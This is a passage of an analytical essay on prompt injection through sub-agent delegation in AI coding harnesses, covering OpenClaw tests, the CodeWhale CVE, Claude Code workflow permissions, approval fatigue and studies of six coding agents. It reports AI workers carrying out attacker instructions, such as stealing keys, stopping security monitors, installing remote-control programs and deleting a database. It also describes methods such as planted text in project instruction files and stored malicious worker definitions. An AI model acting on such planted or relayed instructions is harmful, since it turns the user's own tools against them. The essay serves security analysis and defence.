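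If the harness copies the parent's whole memory at every spawn call, text planted in the main agent's memory will reach all its descendants. Cai and colleagues derive this result from their model and treat it as the worst case. A worker that starts with only a short task description does not receive the planted text unless the description includes it.

This result doesn't show that every OpenClaw worker received its parent's whole conversation. According to OpenClaw's documentation as of May 2026, workers started with a blank conversation by default, and only those tied to a chat thread received a copy of the parent's conversation by default. Discord was the only service that supported thread-tied workers, and the test took place on Discord. The researchers may therefore have tested thread-tied workers, or the default may have changed after the version they tested.

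Copied memory also goes out of date. If a user finds planted text and removes it from the parent's conversation, a worker created earlier still has its copy and may act on it. That worker also misses any correction or new restriction that exists only in the parent's conversation. Copying less to the worker makes these problems less likely, but a running worker still isn't notified of changes.

To test for missing access control, the researchers created a worker whose opening task had nothing to do with running commands. They then instructed it to run a harmful program, disguised to get around the model vendor's safeguards, and to make the program start again at each login. The worker did so, and OpenClaw neither blocked the steps nor asked for confirmation. Because the program was disguised, the test is better evidence of what the harness permitted than of how readily a model would do harm.

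The researchers had enabled shell access for the parent too, so this test shows a child receiving authority its parent already had, not gaining more. The sandbox advisories are stronger evidence of a gain, because in those cases the child could do something its parent could not.

In another test, one worker stopped a sibling when the researchers told it to. OpenClaw had restricted control of siblings in version 2026.3.11, and the tested version, 3.13, is presumably 2026.3.13, so the restriction should have applied. Cai and colleagues attribute the act to the worker's reasoning rather than a separate tool call, but a model can't stop a process without using some tool. The worker may have used its shell or a control route that the fix didn't cover. Without knowing which tool it used, we can't conclude that the fix failed.

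These tests are all demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts the researchers made or how often they succeeded. It also assumes that an attacker has already compromised one agent, and in the access-control test the researchers gave the worker its instructions directly. The results therefore show what could follow a successful injection, but not how likely one is.

### Other models and other frameworks

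Cai and colleagues repeated the tests with models from five more vendors: MiniMax M2.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. The problems appeared with all five. The researchers conclude that the harness is at fault and that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

The first part of this conclusion is convincing. The harness controls whether a worker has a shell, regardless of the model. The second part goes too far, because a more resistant model is less likely to follow planted text, and a worker that ignores the text won't use its shell for the attacker. One success with each model doesn't show whether the five were equally easy to compromise. But even with a better model, the worker still has an unnecessary shell that an attacker can use if an attack succeeds.

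The researchers also compared OpenClaw with two other open-source frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes. Both create workers only for single tasks and give them a prompt written for their role, so planted text in the parent's conversation reaches a child only if the parent passes it on. Neither has long-running workers that the user can talk to, so the demonstration in which such a worker stopped a sibling doesn't apply to them. But when a worker calls a tool, neither framework checks whether the worker's role permits it. Hermes checks commands for certain keywords and asks the user to confirm critical commands. This makes an attack harder, but the user makes the final decision and may not understand the command.

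Cai and colleagues attribute the two frameworks' better results to their smaller range of features, not to deliberate security design, so a new feature could introduce the problem later. For someone choosing a framework today, though, a missing feature is at least as safe as one with a correct check, and OpenClaw's advisories show how many checks a framework with more features has to get right.

### Later defaults in OpenClaw

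By October 2026, OpenClaw had tightened its limits on what workers inherit. Its *Sub-agent tool policy* lists tools that ordinary workers never get, including the gateway tool for changing OpenClaw's configuration and the tools for scheduling jobs and messaging other sessions. The harness applies these bans on every turn, using the worker's stored record, and the usual settings for allowing tools can't lift them. Under the attenuation rule, a worker also normally can't have tools that its creator's settings forbid.

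Another default became looser. In May, workers couldn't create workers of their own. By October, they could do so down to a depth of five layers, still with up to five active children each. An operator who had set neither limit went from a maximum of five workers under one main agent to

5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ + 5⁵ = 3,905.

Few jobs would come near that number, and OpenClaw separately limits how many children of one session can run at once. In May, the limit of eight running workers covered the whole system, but by October each session that created workers had its own limit of eight. If planted text spreads from parent to child, it can reach many more workers in the larger tree. A later version of the documentation also says that the built-in bans don't apply to one kind of worker, a persistent session that the user can see and type in. Limits inherited from the parent still apply to it.

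OpenClaw allows one exception to attenuation. An operator can let an agent that is barred from running commands or editing files delegate work to a particular coding agent that is allowed to. The operator grants this permission in the configuration, and the model can't grant it in a spawn call. The exception lifts only the bans in the first agent's settings, so a sandbox or a system-wide ban still applies to the coding agent. If the harness can't apply the exception safely, it refuses to create the coding agent. The coding agent can create helpers with the same permission but can't pass it to a different agent.

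This is nearly the same as the repository example, with an orchestrator that has no shell and a builder that does. The operator has openly chosen this arrangement and can withdraw it, which is better than a harness supplying the shell by default. However, planted text can still influence the task that the first agent hands over.

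## Workers that run commands without a new confirmation

A worker's tool set determines which commands it can run, but a separate setting determines whether anyone sees a command first. A user may reasonably give a builder a shell and still expect to approve the commands it runs. In May 2026, the developers of one coding agent disclosed a flaw in which, once the user had approved the creation of a worker, the harness let the worker run any command without further approval.

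### CVE-2026-45374

The agent is CodeWhale, a terminal program for coding with models from DeepSeek and other providers, which was called DeepSeek TUI until 23 May 2026. Its tool `task_create` creates a worker for a "durable" task, one whose progress the program records. The harness always required the user to confirm this call. In the example from GitHub's *GHSA-72W5-PF8H-XFP4* (2026), the task was to deal with the to-do notes in a source file and write a README, the page that introduces a project. The user saw a harmless request and approved it.

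The harness then gave the worker two settings that the prompt hadn't mentioned, `allow_shell` and `auto_approve`. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45374* (2026), both were on by default, so the model didn't have to request them.

Planted text reached the worker through AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file, which the harness included in the worker's prompt. 47Cid, whom the developers credit with reporting the flaw, disguised an instruction in that file as one of the project's conventions. The worker then ran a command that contacted an outside server, and the user saw no confirmation prompt. The demonstration did no damage, but an attacker could have used the same method to steal files or install a program.

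Each default is easier to understand by itself. The example configuration in DeepSeek TUI's *deepseek-tui 0.3.20*, an early release, already had the shell switched on, which is reasonable for a coding agent that asks before it runs anything. The model's instructions in *deepseek-tui 0.6.5* listed shell commands and the creation of workers as separate actions that each needed approval. Auto-approve also has an obvious use for a worker that runs in the background. The shell default was in the program's general configuration code and the auto-approve default was in the code that manages tasks, so the developers may never have considered the two together. GitHub doesn't explain how the combination arose.

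Neither agent gained a tool here under the definition used for the repository example. The main agent normally had a shell too, and the worker had one before it followed the stranger's instruction. But the user lost the chance to refuse the worker's commands. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the worker could take actions alone that the main agent could take only with the user's agreement.

The official record, the CVE Program's *CodeWhale* (2026), dates from 28 May and gives the flaw a severity of 9.6 out of 10. GitHub assigned that score on the basis that the attack is easy and requires no account, but that a user has to take part, for example by opening the project and approving the task. NVD's *CVE-2026-45374 Detail* (2026) adds no separate assessment. On 30 May, CISA noted that a demonstration of the attack existed, that attackers couldn't readily automate it, and that success would give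 them total control of the affected software. The record lists the product as CodeWhale, but every affected version came out under the old name, DeepSeek TUI, so someone who checks the product field for that name could miss the record.

### What the developers changed

According to CodeWhale's *Changelog* (2026), the fix appeared in version 0.8.26 on 9 May, five days before GitHub published the advisory and 19 days before the official record. In a one-line entry, the developers state that they tightened the default privileges of workers created through `task_create` and promise details later.

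The advisory lists three suggested changes: leaving out the shell unless someone asked for it, dropping the automatic approval so that a worker would follow the setting of the user's session, and showing the user, in the prompt for creating the worker, that the model was requesting a shell. The changelog doesn't identify which of these the developers adopted in 0.8.26. CodeWhale's later documentation, *Modes and Permission Postures*, confirms a version of the first, in which a durable task now receives a shell only if its settings explicitly grant one.

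From version 0.8.40, released on 21 May, workers in roles meant for writing code can edit files even when the session is not on auto-approve. Workers in read-only roles or the default role can edit files only if the session is on auto-approve. Workers in any role still need the session to be on auto-approve to run a shell command.

GitLab describes an earlier flaw in the same program, fixed in version 0.8.23, that did not involve creating a worker. The project's instruction file, AGENTS.md, could include an instruction for the model to run the project's tests as soon as a session began. Running the tests in a stranger's repository means running code the stranger wrote.

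### The four combinations

CodeWhale's two settings can each be on or off, which gives four kinds of worker. The table covers workers that can also read and edit files.

| Shell | Auto-approve | What the worker can do | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | Run any command unseen | The CodeWhale flaw |
| Off | On | Edit files and use its other tools unseen, but run no commands | A planted edit that takes effect later |
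| On | Off | Run any command the user approves | The user approves a harmful command |
| Off | Off | Read, and make the edits the user approves | A misleading report, or a harmful edit that the user approves |

If the developers had changed only the shell default, the worker that writes the README would no longer have its most dangerous tool and couldn't contact a server through a shell command. But it would still act without confirmation, and nobody would see its edits as it made them, so planted text could still lead it to add a command to a build script. If the worker also had a tool for fetching web pages, it could use that unseen too.

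Changing only the auto-approve default would have added the missing confirmation but left the worker with a shell it didn't need for a README. Every command would go to the user, who might notice an unfamiliar web address or approve the tenth request of the afternoon without looking.

A rough calculation shows how the two repairs differ. Let *i* be the probability that the worker follows planted text and tries to run a harmful command, and let *r* be the probability that the user rejects that command on seeing it. The probability that the command runs is

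- *i* with a shell and auto-approve,
- *i*(1 − *r*) with a shell and confirmation,
- 0 without a shell.

If *i* is 2% and the user catches half of such commands, confirmation reduces the risk to 1%. Removing the shell reduces the risk to zero even if the user is inattentive, but this applies only to commands and only to workers that can do their job without a shell. The builder in the repository example needs one, so only the first two lines are options for it. Confirmation therefore matters most when the user was right to grant the shell.

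### Why approving a worker does not approve its commands

An approval can cover only what the harness showed the user and what the user could reasonably have inferred from it. CodeWhale showed the user one or two lines about to-do notes and a README. It could not have shown the worker's commands, because the worker chose them later, after the project's files and instructions had been added to its prompt.

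The commands therefore depended on text that the user may never have read, some of it written by an attacker. If approving the task also counted as approving the commands, the attacker could write a command that already had the user's approval. If the user had been asked about the command itself, they would have seen that a documentation job was contacting an unknown server.

This argument applies even when the builder should have a shell. In the repository example, a user who knows that the builder needs a shell can explicitly approve it without having seen the stranger's command. A developer who fixes only how tools are allocated will leave this builder as vulnerable as before.

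A check on inherited powers would have missed the CodeWhale flaw too. The parent rule, P(*b*) ⊆ P(*a*), accepts a worker with a shell if the main agent has one. The companion rule, R(*a*) ⊆ R(*b*), would have caught the flaw if the developers counted confirmation among the restrictions a child must keep. But that rule helps only when the parent itself needs confirmation. If the user has switched confirmation off for the session, the worker has no such requirement to inherit, and the rule does not settle whether the user meant to switch it off for workers as well.

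### Claude Code's workflow workers

Dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature that creates workers, raised that question. Anthropic's documentation stated that these workers always ran in acceptEdits mode, which allows limited file editing without approval and little else, whatever mode the user's session was in. The security company PromptArmor reported in *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* that the workers actually inherited the session's mode. It confirmed this in version 2.1.168, shortly before Anthropic was due to turn the feature on for all users on 8 June 2026.

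In a session where the user had bypassed approvals, a workflow worker could run shell commands, call outside tool servers, use the network and edit protected files without a confirmation prompt. PromptArmor advised concerned organisations to turn workflows off through Claude Code's managed settings. Its post includes no reply from Anthropic and describes no attack with planted text. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors vendors' products for changes of this kind.

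Although a user who bypasses approvals has already agreed to unseen commands, and Claude Code's ordinary workers also inherit a session's more permissive modes, the documentation gave users a reason to treat workflow workers as safer than the session. Someone could have sent one to read a stranger's repository precisely because its mode was supposed to be stricter. An administrator who allowed workflows for the same reason would have been mistaken about every session in a looser mode. If the session was one in which Claude Code asks before each edit, inheritance would have made the workers stricter than documented, which is inconvenient but safe.

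CodeWhale's worker ignored the session's setting, and the advisory's second suggestion was to make it inherit that setting. Claude Code's workers did inherit the setting, which was a fault because Anthropic had told users something else. Either rule can be defended, but users can only consent to a rule if the harness behaves as documented. Anthropic could therefore have fixed this by changing the behaviour or correcting the documentation.

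### Implied approval of the means

A user who approves a task has also approved the ordinary means of doing it. For example, a worker that fixes a bug has to run the tests, and the user would learn nothing new from a prompt before every test run.

This is right about ordinary means, and it explains why CodeWhale lets a worker in a code-writing role edit files without asking. But it doesn't extend to everything the worker comes to think is necessary. In the demonstration, the worker had a reason to contact the server, because the project's conventions appeared to require it, but that reason came from the attacker. Consent inferred from a task has to rest on what the user understood the task to involve, and no user would expect a README to involve an unknown server.

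A harness can't tell which means a user had in mind, but it can ask in advance. When the orchestrator creates a worker, the confirmation prompt could state that the worker may edit files and run commands in the project folder, but may not use the network or read anything outside the folder. Once the user approves these limits, the harness asks again only if the worker tries to exceed them. The advisory's third suggestion, a notice that the worker will have a shell, is a small version of this.

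Such a prompt is useful only if the harness enforces the limits it states, as the Claude Code case shows. The limits also need to be narrow. "May run commands" covers nearly every harmful act available to the user's account, so a user who approves it without limits on files and network access hasn't agreed to anything specific. Even tight limits allow some harm, since a worker confined to the project folder can still delete the project.

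There is some evidence that people pay attention to decisions of this size. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A description of a worker and its limits is more like a plan than a single command. But people often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the 39% figure doesn't establish that they would notice a dangerous limit.

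### When nobody is there to ask

Background workers are useful because nobody has to wait for them, but a confirmation prompt needs someone to answer it. OneDev, a platform for hosting and building software, had this problem with OpenCode, another coding agent. OneDev's support staff explain in *Getting Sub-agents to work in workspaces* that OpenCode and its workers ask for permission by default, and that a session can hang if nobody is there to answer. OneDev's built-in templates therefore start OpenCode with an option that skips permission prompts.

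Many background workers, though, run while the user is still working with the orchestrator in the same window and can answer a request. CodeWhale now passes these requests up to the user. When a session is in its asking mode and a worker attempts an action its role doesn't cover, the main interface shows a prompt with the worker's identifier. The worker visibly waits until the harness returns the user's answer. This works even if the main agent is also waiting for an approval. If the program is running somewhere that can't display a prompt, the harness refuses the action and tells the worker why.

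A worker's confirmation request is harder for the user to judge than one from the main agent, because the user hasn't followed what the worker was doing. The request should therefore include the exact command, the folder it will run in and the worker's task. The worker's explanation of why it needs the command is less reliable, because it may repeat planted text. The orchestrator shouldn't answer for the user, because it may have read the same text.

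For unattended work, refusing unapproved commands is the safer default. *Permission modes*, from the data company Snowflake, recommends keeping prompts on for a task scheduled overnight. The task will stall if it reaches a prompt, but Snowflake considers this safer than automatic approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* describes a similar principle in its software for testing models, which rejects any tool call that no approval rule covers once approval is switched on.

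If a nightly job fails twice a week because it stops at a confirmation prompt, its owner will probably turn the prompts off. Snowflake suggests running a new task once by hand and approving the tools it needs, so that later runs proceed without confirmation. This is probably enough for a tool that only reads a fixed table. But if the job reads web pages or customers' files, one of them may contain text that an attacker planted after the approval, and the job will use the approved tools on the attacker's behalf.

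This is the "allow-once / run-many" approval that NVIDIA's red team considers inadequate for actions that break isolation, such as opening a network connection. The team recommends approving each of these actions individually but doesn't list this as a mandatory control, and its judgement doesn't imply that every command needs confirmation. The CodeWhale prompt was weaker than the practice NVIDIA criticises. CodeWhale's user approved an unlimited number of commands without seeing any, whereas a person who approves a network connection once has seen at least that connection.

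The most permissive form of run-many approval is a mode that runs actions without review. LangChain's *approval modes* describes one, called YOLO, in the company's coding agent. The user must accept a warning about the risk the first time, so they at least learn what the mode does, unlike CodeWhale's user. The program then stores the answer and doesn't show the warning again.

An unattended worker can also run without approvals if a boundary limits the damage it can do. A job that runs in a disposable container, with no valuable credentials and a short list of permitted websites, can make most of its own decisions. Somebody must choose that boundary before the job starts, because an option that skips prompts doesn't supply one.

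### When people stop reading

The best-supported objection is that confirmations don't work. If people approve whatever appears, requiring confirmation for every command adds extra clicks without improving safety. In that case, *r* in the earlier calculation falls to zero and the second line equals the first.

Anthropic's figures for June 2026 describe how far users of Claude Code's command-line version had gone in removing the prompts:

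| Habit | Share |
|---|---|
| Active users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permissions bypassed | 25% |

The first share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were also broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which are nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case 48% of active users had such a broad rule, or only of those who had written a rule, in which case about 24% did.

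Anthropic published the figures while explaining why it had made an automatic reviewer the default, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval. The counts of rules and bypassed sessions still record what users did directly, but the 3% rejection rate is harder to interpret. If users saw 1,000 requests, two of them harmful, and rejected 30, those 30 could include both harmful requests or neither. The rejection rate would also be low if nearly all requests were harmless. To measure whether people catch attacks, researchers would have to mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users refuse.

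CodeWhale's default is unjustified even if the figures mean that only a minority of users read the prompts. Users who click "don't ask again" make that choice themselves, perhaps unwisely, and can reverse it, whereas CodeWhale made it for people who had left the prompts on, including those who read them. The figures are still a strong reason not to fix the flaw by sending every command from every worker to the user for approval. With five workers running at once, the prompts would come several times as fast, and each would concern a job that the user wasn't following.

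The better response is to ask the user less often, and NVIDIA's team proposes four tiers for this. The organisation first forbids access to certain critical files, and users cannot override this by approving a request. The agent may then read and write freely in its project folder, except for configuration files. The organisation also permits some specific operations outside the folder in advance, such as reading one particular key. The harness blocks everything else unless the user approves each case. If a builder runs 100 commands and five need something outside the sandbox, the user sees five prompts, each for an action that could do real harm. The team also suggests a short list of permitted network destinations, for the same reason.

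Under this scheme, the sandbox does most of what confirmations did badly, and the remaining prompts are rare enough for users to read. *Modes and Permission Postures* describes a related arrangement in another program, DeepSeek Harness. If the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it once, giving a justification and requesting only the extra access the command needs. An approval covers only that attempt. If the user refuses or cancels, or nobody is available to answer, the command doesn't run.

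### What a confirmation should be tied to

Even when people read a confirmation prompt, it can be tied to the wrong thing. The clearest choice is to tie it to the exact command, with all its arguments. Zed's *tool permissions* describes a common compromise in the Zed code editor. The user writes patterns, and the harness compares them with the full text of each shell command. Some patterns approve a command, others block it, and others force a prompt regardless of other settings. Patterns that force a prompt are useful for workers because a user can allow routine commands and still require a prompt for any that publish code or contact a server.

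Patterns can be broader than they look. A rule that approves every command beginning with "python" approves anything that someone can write in Python. According to an Anthropic engineering post, when a user enters auto mode, Claude Code drops the rules it recognises as allowing arbitrary code to run, including those for whole shells, script interpreters and the run commands of package managers. Anthropic calls its list of such rules a best effort.

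CodeWhale has loosened its approval rules to make the agent easier to use. In early versions, if a user denied one call, the program automatically denied every later call to the same tool, which made the agent hard to use. By version 0.8.38, a denial applied only to the exact call. Version 0.8.39 broadened approvals for a whole session, so they again cover a family of similar commands. According to CodeWhale, approving `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust project, also approves the same command with an option for a release build.

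The two commands do nearly the same job, so grouping them spares the user a prompt that would add almost nothing. But a refusal now covers one command and an approval covers several, so a mistaken approval has wider effects than a mistaken refusal. If a worker creates further workers, the harness also needs a rule for whether a session approval extends to them. A user who approved a command for the main agent has not approved it for a worker that has just read a stranger's file.

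Even an approval of the exact command can go out of date. `cargo build` can run a build script from the project itself, so if a worker changes that script after the user approves the command, the same command runs different code. A harness could record a fingerprint of each script that an approved command will run, and ask again when one changes. This works for a handful of known scripts, but it becomes impractical when a command downloads hundreds of packages, each of which may run its own code. In that case, limiting file and network access protects the user better than another confirmation.

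## Why a worker trusts the task it is handed

If users stop reading confirmation prompts, a worker could still protect them by refusing to run a harmful command. Models refuse many such commands, and in their developers' tests the newest ones rarely follow planted text. Those tests normally deliver the text in a file, web page or other tool result. The same text may instead reach a worker as its assigned task, and developers train models to carry out the tasks they receive.

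### Levels of instruction

A model's context contains the user's requests, the model's own replies, tool results, and a system message in which the developer sets general rules. Instructions from these sources can conflict.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were easy to attack because they often gave text from every source the same priority. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. They proposed ranking the sources from highest to lowest priority, starting with system messages, followed by user messages, the model's own output, and tool results.

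Under this scheme, the model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the aims of the levels above it. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, the chatbot should agree when a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not when the customer orders it to sell a car for a dollar. The model should ignore an instruction that doesn't fit, and refuse to continue only if it has no other way to proceed.

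Wallace and colleagues taught the first half of this rule by splitting requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placing the parts at different levels. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second half, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranking instruction. They treated every instruction on a web page as one to ignore. A second model, which they rewarded for misleading the first, wrote the injections for this part of the training.

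The trained model resisted attacks much better, including kinds left out of its training, but it sometimes refused harmless requests. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but developers still use the idea. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and the higher level takes priority in a conflict. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* names the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users. Anthropic's ranking is less strict than OpenAI's, according to *When Context Gets Root*, but in both, the source of a text limits how far it may direct the model.

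### How delegation changes the level

The harness presents a delegated task as a user message, so when the orchestrator copies an instruction from the stranger's file into the task, it appears to the builder to come from the user. The builder cannot tell from its context that the instruction came from the file.

Harnesses put a worker's task in a user message so that the model will act on it. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in tool results might ignore its own task if the task arrived as a tool result.

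Delegation raises a task's rank even without an attacker. Wallace and colleagues rank user messages above model output, and model output above tool results. The orchestrator's instructions are model output, but the worker receives them as a user message, so they rise one level. If the orchestrator includes a stranger's words from a tool result, those words rise two levels.

Other attacks forge the markers that separate messages, so that a model mistakes a tool result for the user's request. A model can learn to recognise such forgeries. In delegation, the label on the task is real because the harness applied it, and a worker that obeys the task is following its training correctly. Training models to respect levels of authority more strictly therefore doesn't solve this problem, and could make workers more obedient to text placed at the wrong level. A model that objects to a harmful action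 no matter who seems to have requested it would do better.

### A definition of escalation

The researchers behind *When Context Gets Root* define escalation by comparing two levels. For a piece of text *c*, let L₀(*c*) be the level at which it first enters the agent, and let L*ₖ*(*c*) be the level the harness gives it after carrying it through *k* further contexts. With the levels ordered tool < user < system, escalation occurs when

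L*ₖ*(*c*) > L₀(*c*).

In the example, the stranger's instruction enters at the tool level and reaches the builder at the user level, so L₁(*c*) > L₀(*c*).

The text's starting level depends on how it enters, which can differ between files in the same folder. A README that the agent opens with a tool enters at the tool level, but harnesses load some project instruction files automatically. The researchers found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI place these files at the user level, while Qwen Code, Kimi and OpenCode place them at the system level. A stranger who controls such a file therefore starts at the user level or higher and doesn't need to escalate. The planted text in the CodeWhale case was in a file of this kind. The study excluded this route, so its results describe an attacker who starts at a lower level.

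Escalation can also be harmless. If the orchestrator copies a list of libraries from the project's instructions into the builder's task, the list moves from the tool level to the user level, but the builder needs it to do the job. A harness that blocked every escalation would also block much ordinary delegation.

The definition is hardest to apply when the orchestrator restates what it has read. The builder then receives a sentence that the stranger caused but didn't write. A harness that searched the task for text copied from files would miss that sentence, and provenance labels would have to carry over to restatements as well as copies.

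### The test on six coding agents

The researchers, most of them at Nanjing University, paired each of six coding harnesses with one model. The agent had to set up and start a simple to-do list application, and the attacker controlled files in its repository. The attacker's 13 goals included stealing a service's key, deleting the application's database, stopping a security monitor and gaining remote control of the computer. The harmful code was in plain view, so a model that read it had a fair chance of recognising it.

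For comparison, the researchers tried three earlier injection methods, in which the planted text stayed in a file and no worker was involved. They allowed up to ten attempts in each case. The table shows the results with full access, where the harness ran the agents' commands without review. The first column of results shows the best of the three earlier methods.

| Harness and model | Goals reached without delegation | Goals reached with delegation | Success per attempt | Success once relabelled |
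|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% | 100% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% | 96.2% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% | 100% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% | 96.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% | 96.2% |

The earlier methods failed completely on three harnesses and almost completely on two more. With delegation, the attacker reached every goal on all six.

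Workers on Kimi, OpenCode and Gemini CLI occasionally examined the program and asked the user before running it. One Claude Code worker deleted the application's database, then warned the user and asked whether the deletion was intended.

The researchers also compared two Codex runs with the same request. In the first, the main agent found the request in a file, noticed that the program it was supposed to start would let outsiders run commands, and refused. In the second, the main agent delegated the request to a worker that used the same model, and the worker started the program.

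### Where the attempts failed

This kind of attack succeeds only if the orchestrator passes the instruction on and the worker carries it out. If the orchestrator passes it on with probability *e*, and the worker then carries it out with probability *s*, the attack succeeds with probability *e* × *s*.

The averages for Claude Code imply about 41 attempts. In 13 of them the instruction reached a worker, and the worker carried it out all 13 times. So *e* was 13/41, or 31.7%, and *s* was 100%. Claude Code was the hardest of the six to attack because its orchestrator, which received the instruction as part of a file, usually didn't pass it on.

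If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − 0.317)⁵ ≈ 0.85.

With only forty-one attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, which gives a 66% to 96% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Those figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful because an agent that ignores a file once may keep ignoring it for the same reason. In the study, the attacker needed at most five attempts for each goal on Claude Code.

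The 96.2% success rate after relabelling, reported for three of the six harnesses, slightly overstates the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers averaged over the 13 goals, so a goal that took two relabelled attempts counted as 50% and the other twelve as 100%. On each of those three harnesses, 13 of 14 attempts succeeded, or 93%. Over all six harnesses, workers carried out about 78 of 81 relabelled instructions.

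### Planted text that becomes a worker's definition

Harnesses load the stored definitions of custom worker types at the system level, above the user's messages. In a more lasting variant of the attack, a worker that follows planted text stores a definition written by the attacker, and the harness creates workers from that definition in later sessions. Text that began as a tool result then outranks the user's request, and it remains in place even if the user deletes the repository it came from.

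With full access, the first stage installed the attacker's definition in 85% to 100% of attempts on the three harnesses tested. In the second stage, workers reached all 13 goals on every harness when the definition didn't state the harmful behaviour. When the definition stated it outright, workers with full access reached the goal in 46 of the 78 combinations of goal and harness. OpenCode's workers still reached all 13 goals, while Claude Code's reached none.

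Claude Code's refusals are the study's best evidence that a worker's judgement has some value. Its worker had the user's ordinary request to start the application and treated the additional change as unrelated to it. In the delegation attack, the harmful command was the whole task, so the worker had nothing to compare it with. A worker that knows the user's original request may therefore be harder to misuse, although the researchers didn't test this separately.

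NVIDIA's red team treats the rule against writing to configuration files as mandatory. That rule would stop this variant if it covered worker definitions, but it wouldn't stop ordinary delegation, because ordinary delegation changes no files.

Harnesses also give text more authority without creating a worker. Some let an agent schedule a task or set a goal to keep working towards, and later present the stored text to the model as a user message. The researchers tried four such routes in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code and reached all 13 attack goals with each. Preventing agents from creating workers would leave these routes open.

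### How much the study shows

*When Context Gets Root*, a preprint from August 2026, shows signs of haste. One reference is still a placeholder, and some figures in the text differ from those in the tables. For example, the success rate for the stored definition on Claude Code with full access is 100% in the text but 86.7% in the table. These slips don't affect the main delegation results, but they are a reason to treat small differences between harnesses with caution.

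The researchers adapted the attack to the models, so someone who doesn't know which agent a user runs would probably succeed less often. They also stopped at the first success for each goal, so they made very few attempts on the harnesses where the attack succeeded quickly. The attack's 100% success rate against Codex comes from 13 attempts, and a true rate of about 75% could produce the same result. Each harness ran only one model, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Codex may have scored worse than Claude Code because of GPT-5.5, because of its harness, or because the researchers used a different version of the attack on each.

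Delegation changed two things at once, and either could explain why the worker complied. The worker saw the instruction with a higher rank, and it saw a short, plain task without the file that might have aroused suspicion. The comparison with the earlier injection methods doesn't settle which change mattered, because those methods used different text. The two Codex runs come closer to settling this, but they are a single example and the worker again lacked the surrounding file.

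A cleaner experiment would give a worker the same short instruction once as a user message and once as a tool result, with everything else unchanged. If workers trust delegated tasks mainly because user messages rank above tool results, harnesses should label those tasks differently. If the main cause is missing context, telling the worker what the user originally wanted would help more than a new label.

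The study shows that six very different products, using models from 2026, can all carry out an attacker's instruction after delegation. It doesn't measure how often real attackers succeed. The paper mentions neither a report to the vendors nor a reply from them.

### Models that obey other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models that were current in July 2025 to install a program that gave an attacker control of a test computer. In one arrangement, the request was in the user's message. In another, the researchers hid it in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, the agent that read the document couldn't run commands, but it could call a second agent that could.

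Lupinacci and colleagues used six versions of the request, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if even one run succeeded. By that standard, 17 of the 18 models were vulnerable to the direct request, 15 to the hidden one and all 18 to a request from another agent. The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to them.

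This standard hides large differences between models. The table shows how many of the six versions succeeded with each of the four models that most often refused the direct request. The last row shows the share of all versions that succeeded across the 18 models, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Model | Direct request | Hidden in a document | From another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
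| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| All 18 models | about 74% | about 58% | about 81% |

Across all 18 models, a request from another agent worked only slightly more often than a direct request from a user, and five models complied less often when an agent asked. But the four most careful models lost most of their advantage over the others when the request came from an agent. A developer who chose one of them for its refusals would have got much less protection from it as a worker.

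As with *When Context Gets Root*, the comparison isn't like for like. The direct request surrounded the command with urgent, suspicious wording, while the second agent received only the command. The second agent's developer instructions also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The models may have responded to the plainer wording or to those instructions, and trust in other agents may have had little effect. Llama 4 was also the only model that refused every direct version, so the finding that models obey an agent after refusing a person rests on a few models, all more than a year old.

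The researchers then repeated the test with weaker tools on three models. When the second agent could only check whether a network address responds, it picked out the address and ignored the rest of the message. Its tendency to obey did no harm because it had no way to run the attacker's command. When it had a tool whose options could start other programs, the attack worked on all three models.

### What a worker cannot know

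Even a worker with excellent judgement can't tell from a task alone whether the user wants it done, and better training can't change that. Suppose the task is to delete a database. That is the right thing to do if the user is clearing out old test data, and a disaster if a stranger planted the instruction. The worker can recognise that deletion is dangerous, but it receives the same message in both cases.

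A worker could refuse every dangerous task, but then a builder couldn't install anything. It could also ask the user, as a few workers in the study did. That is sensible, but it brings back the confirmation prompt that the worker's judgement was supposed to replace, and whether the prompt appears now depends on a model.

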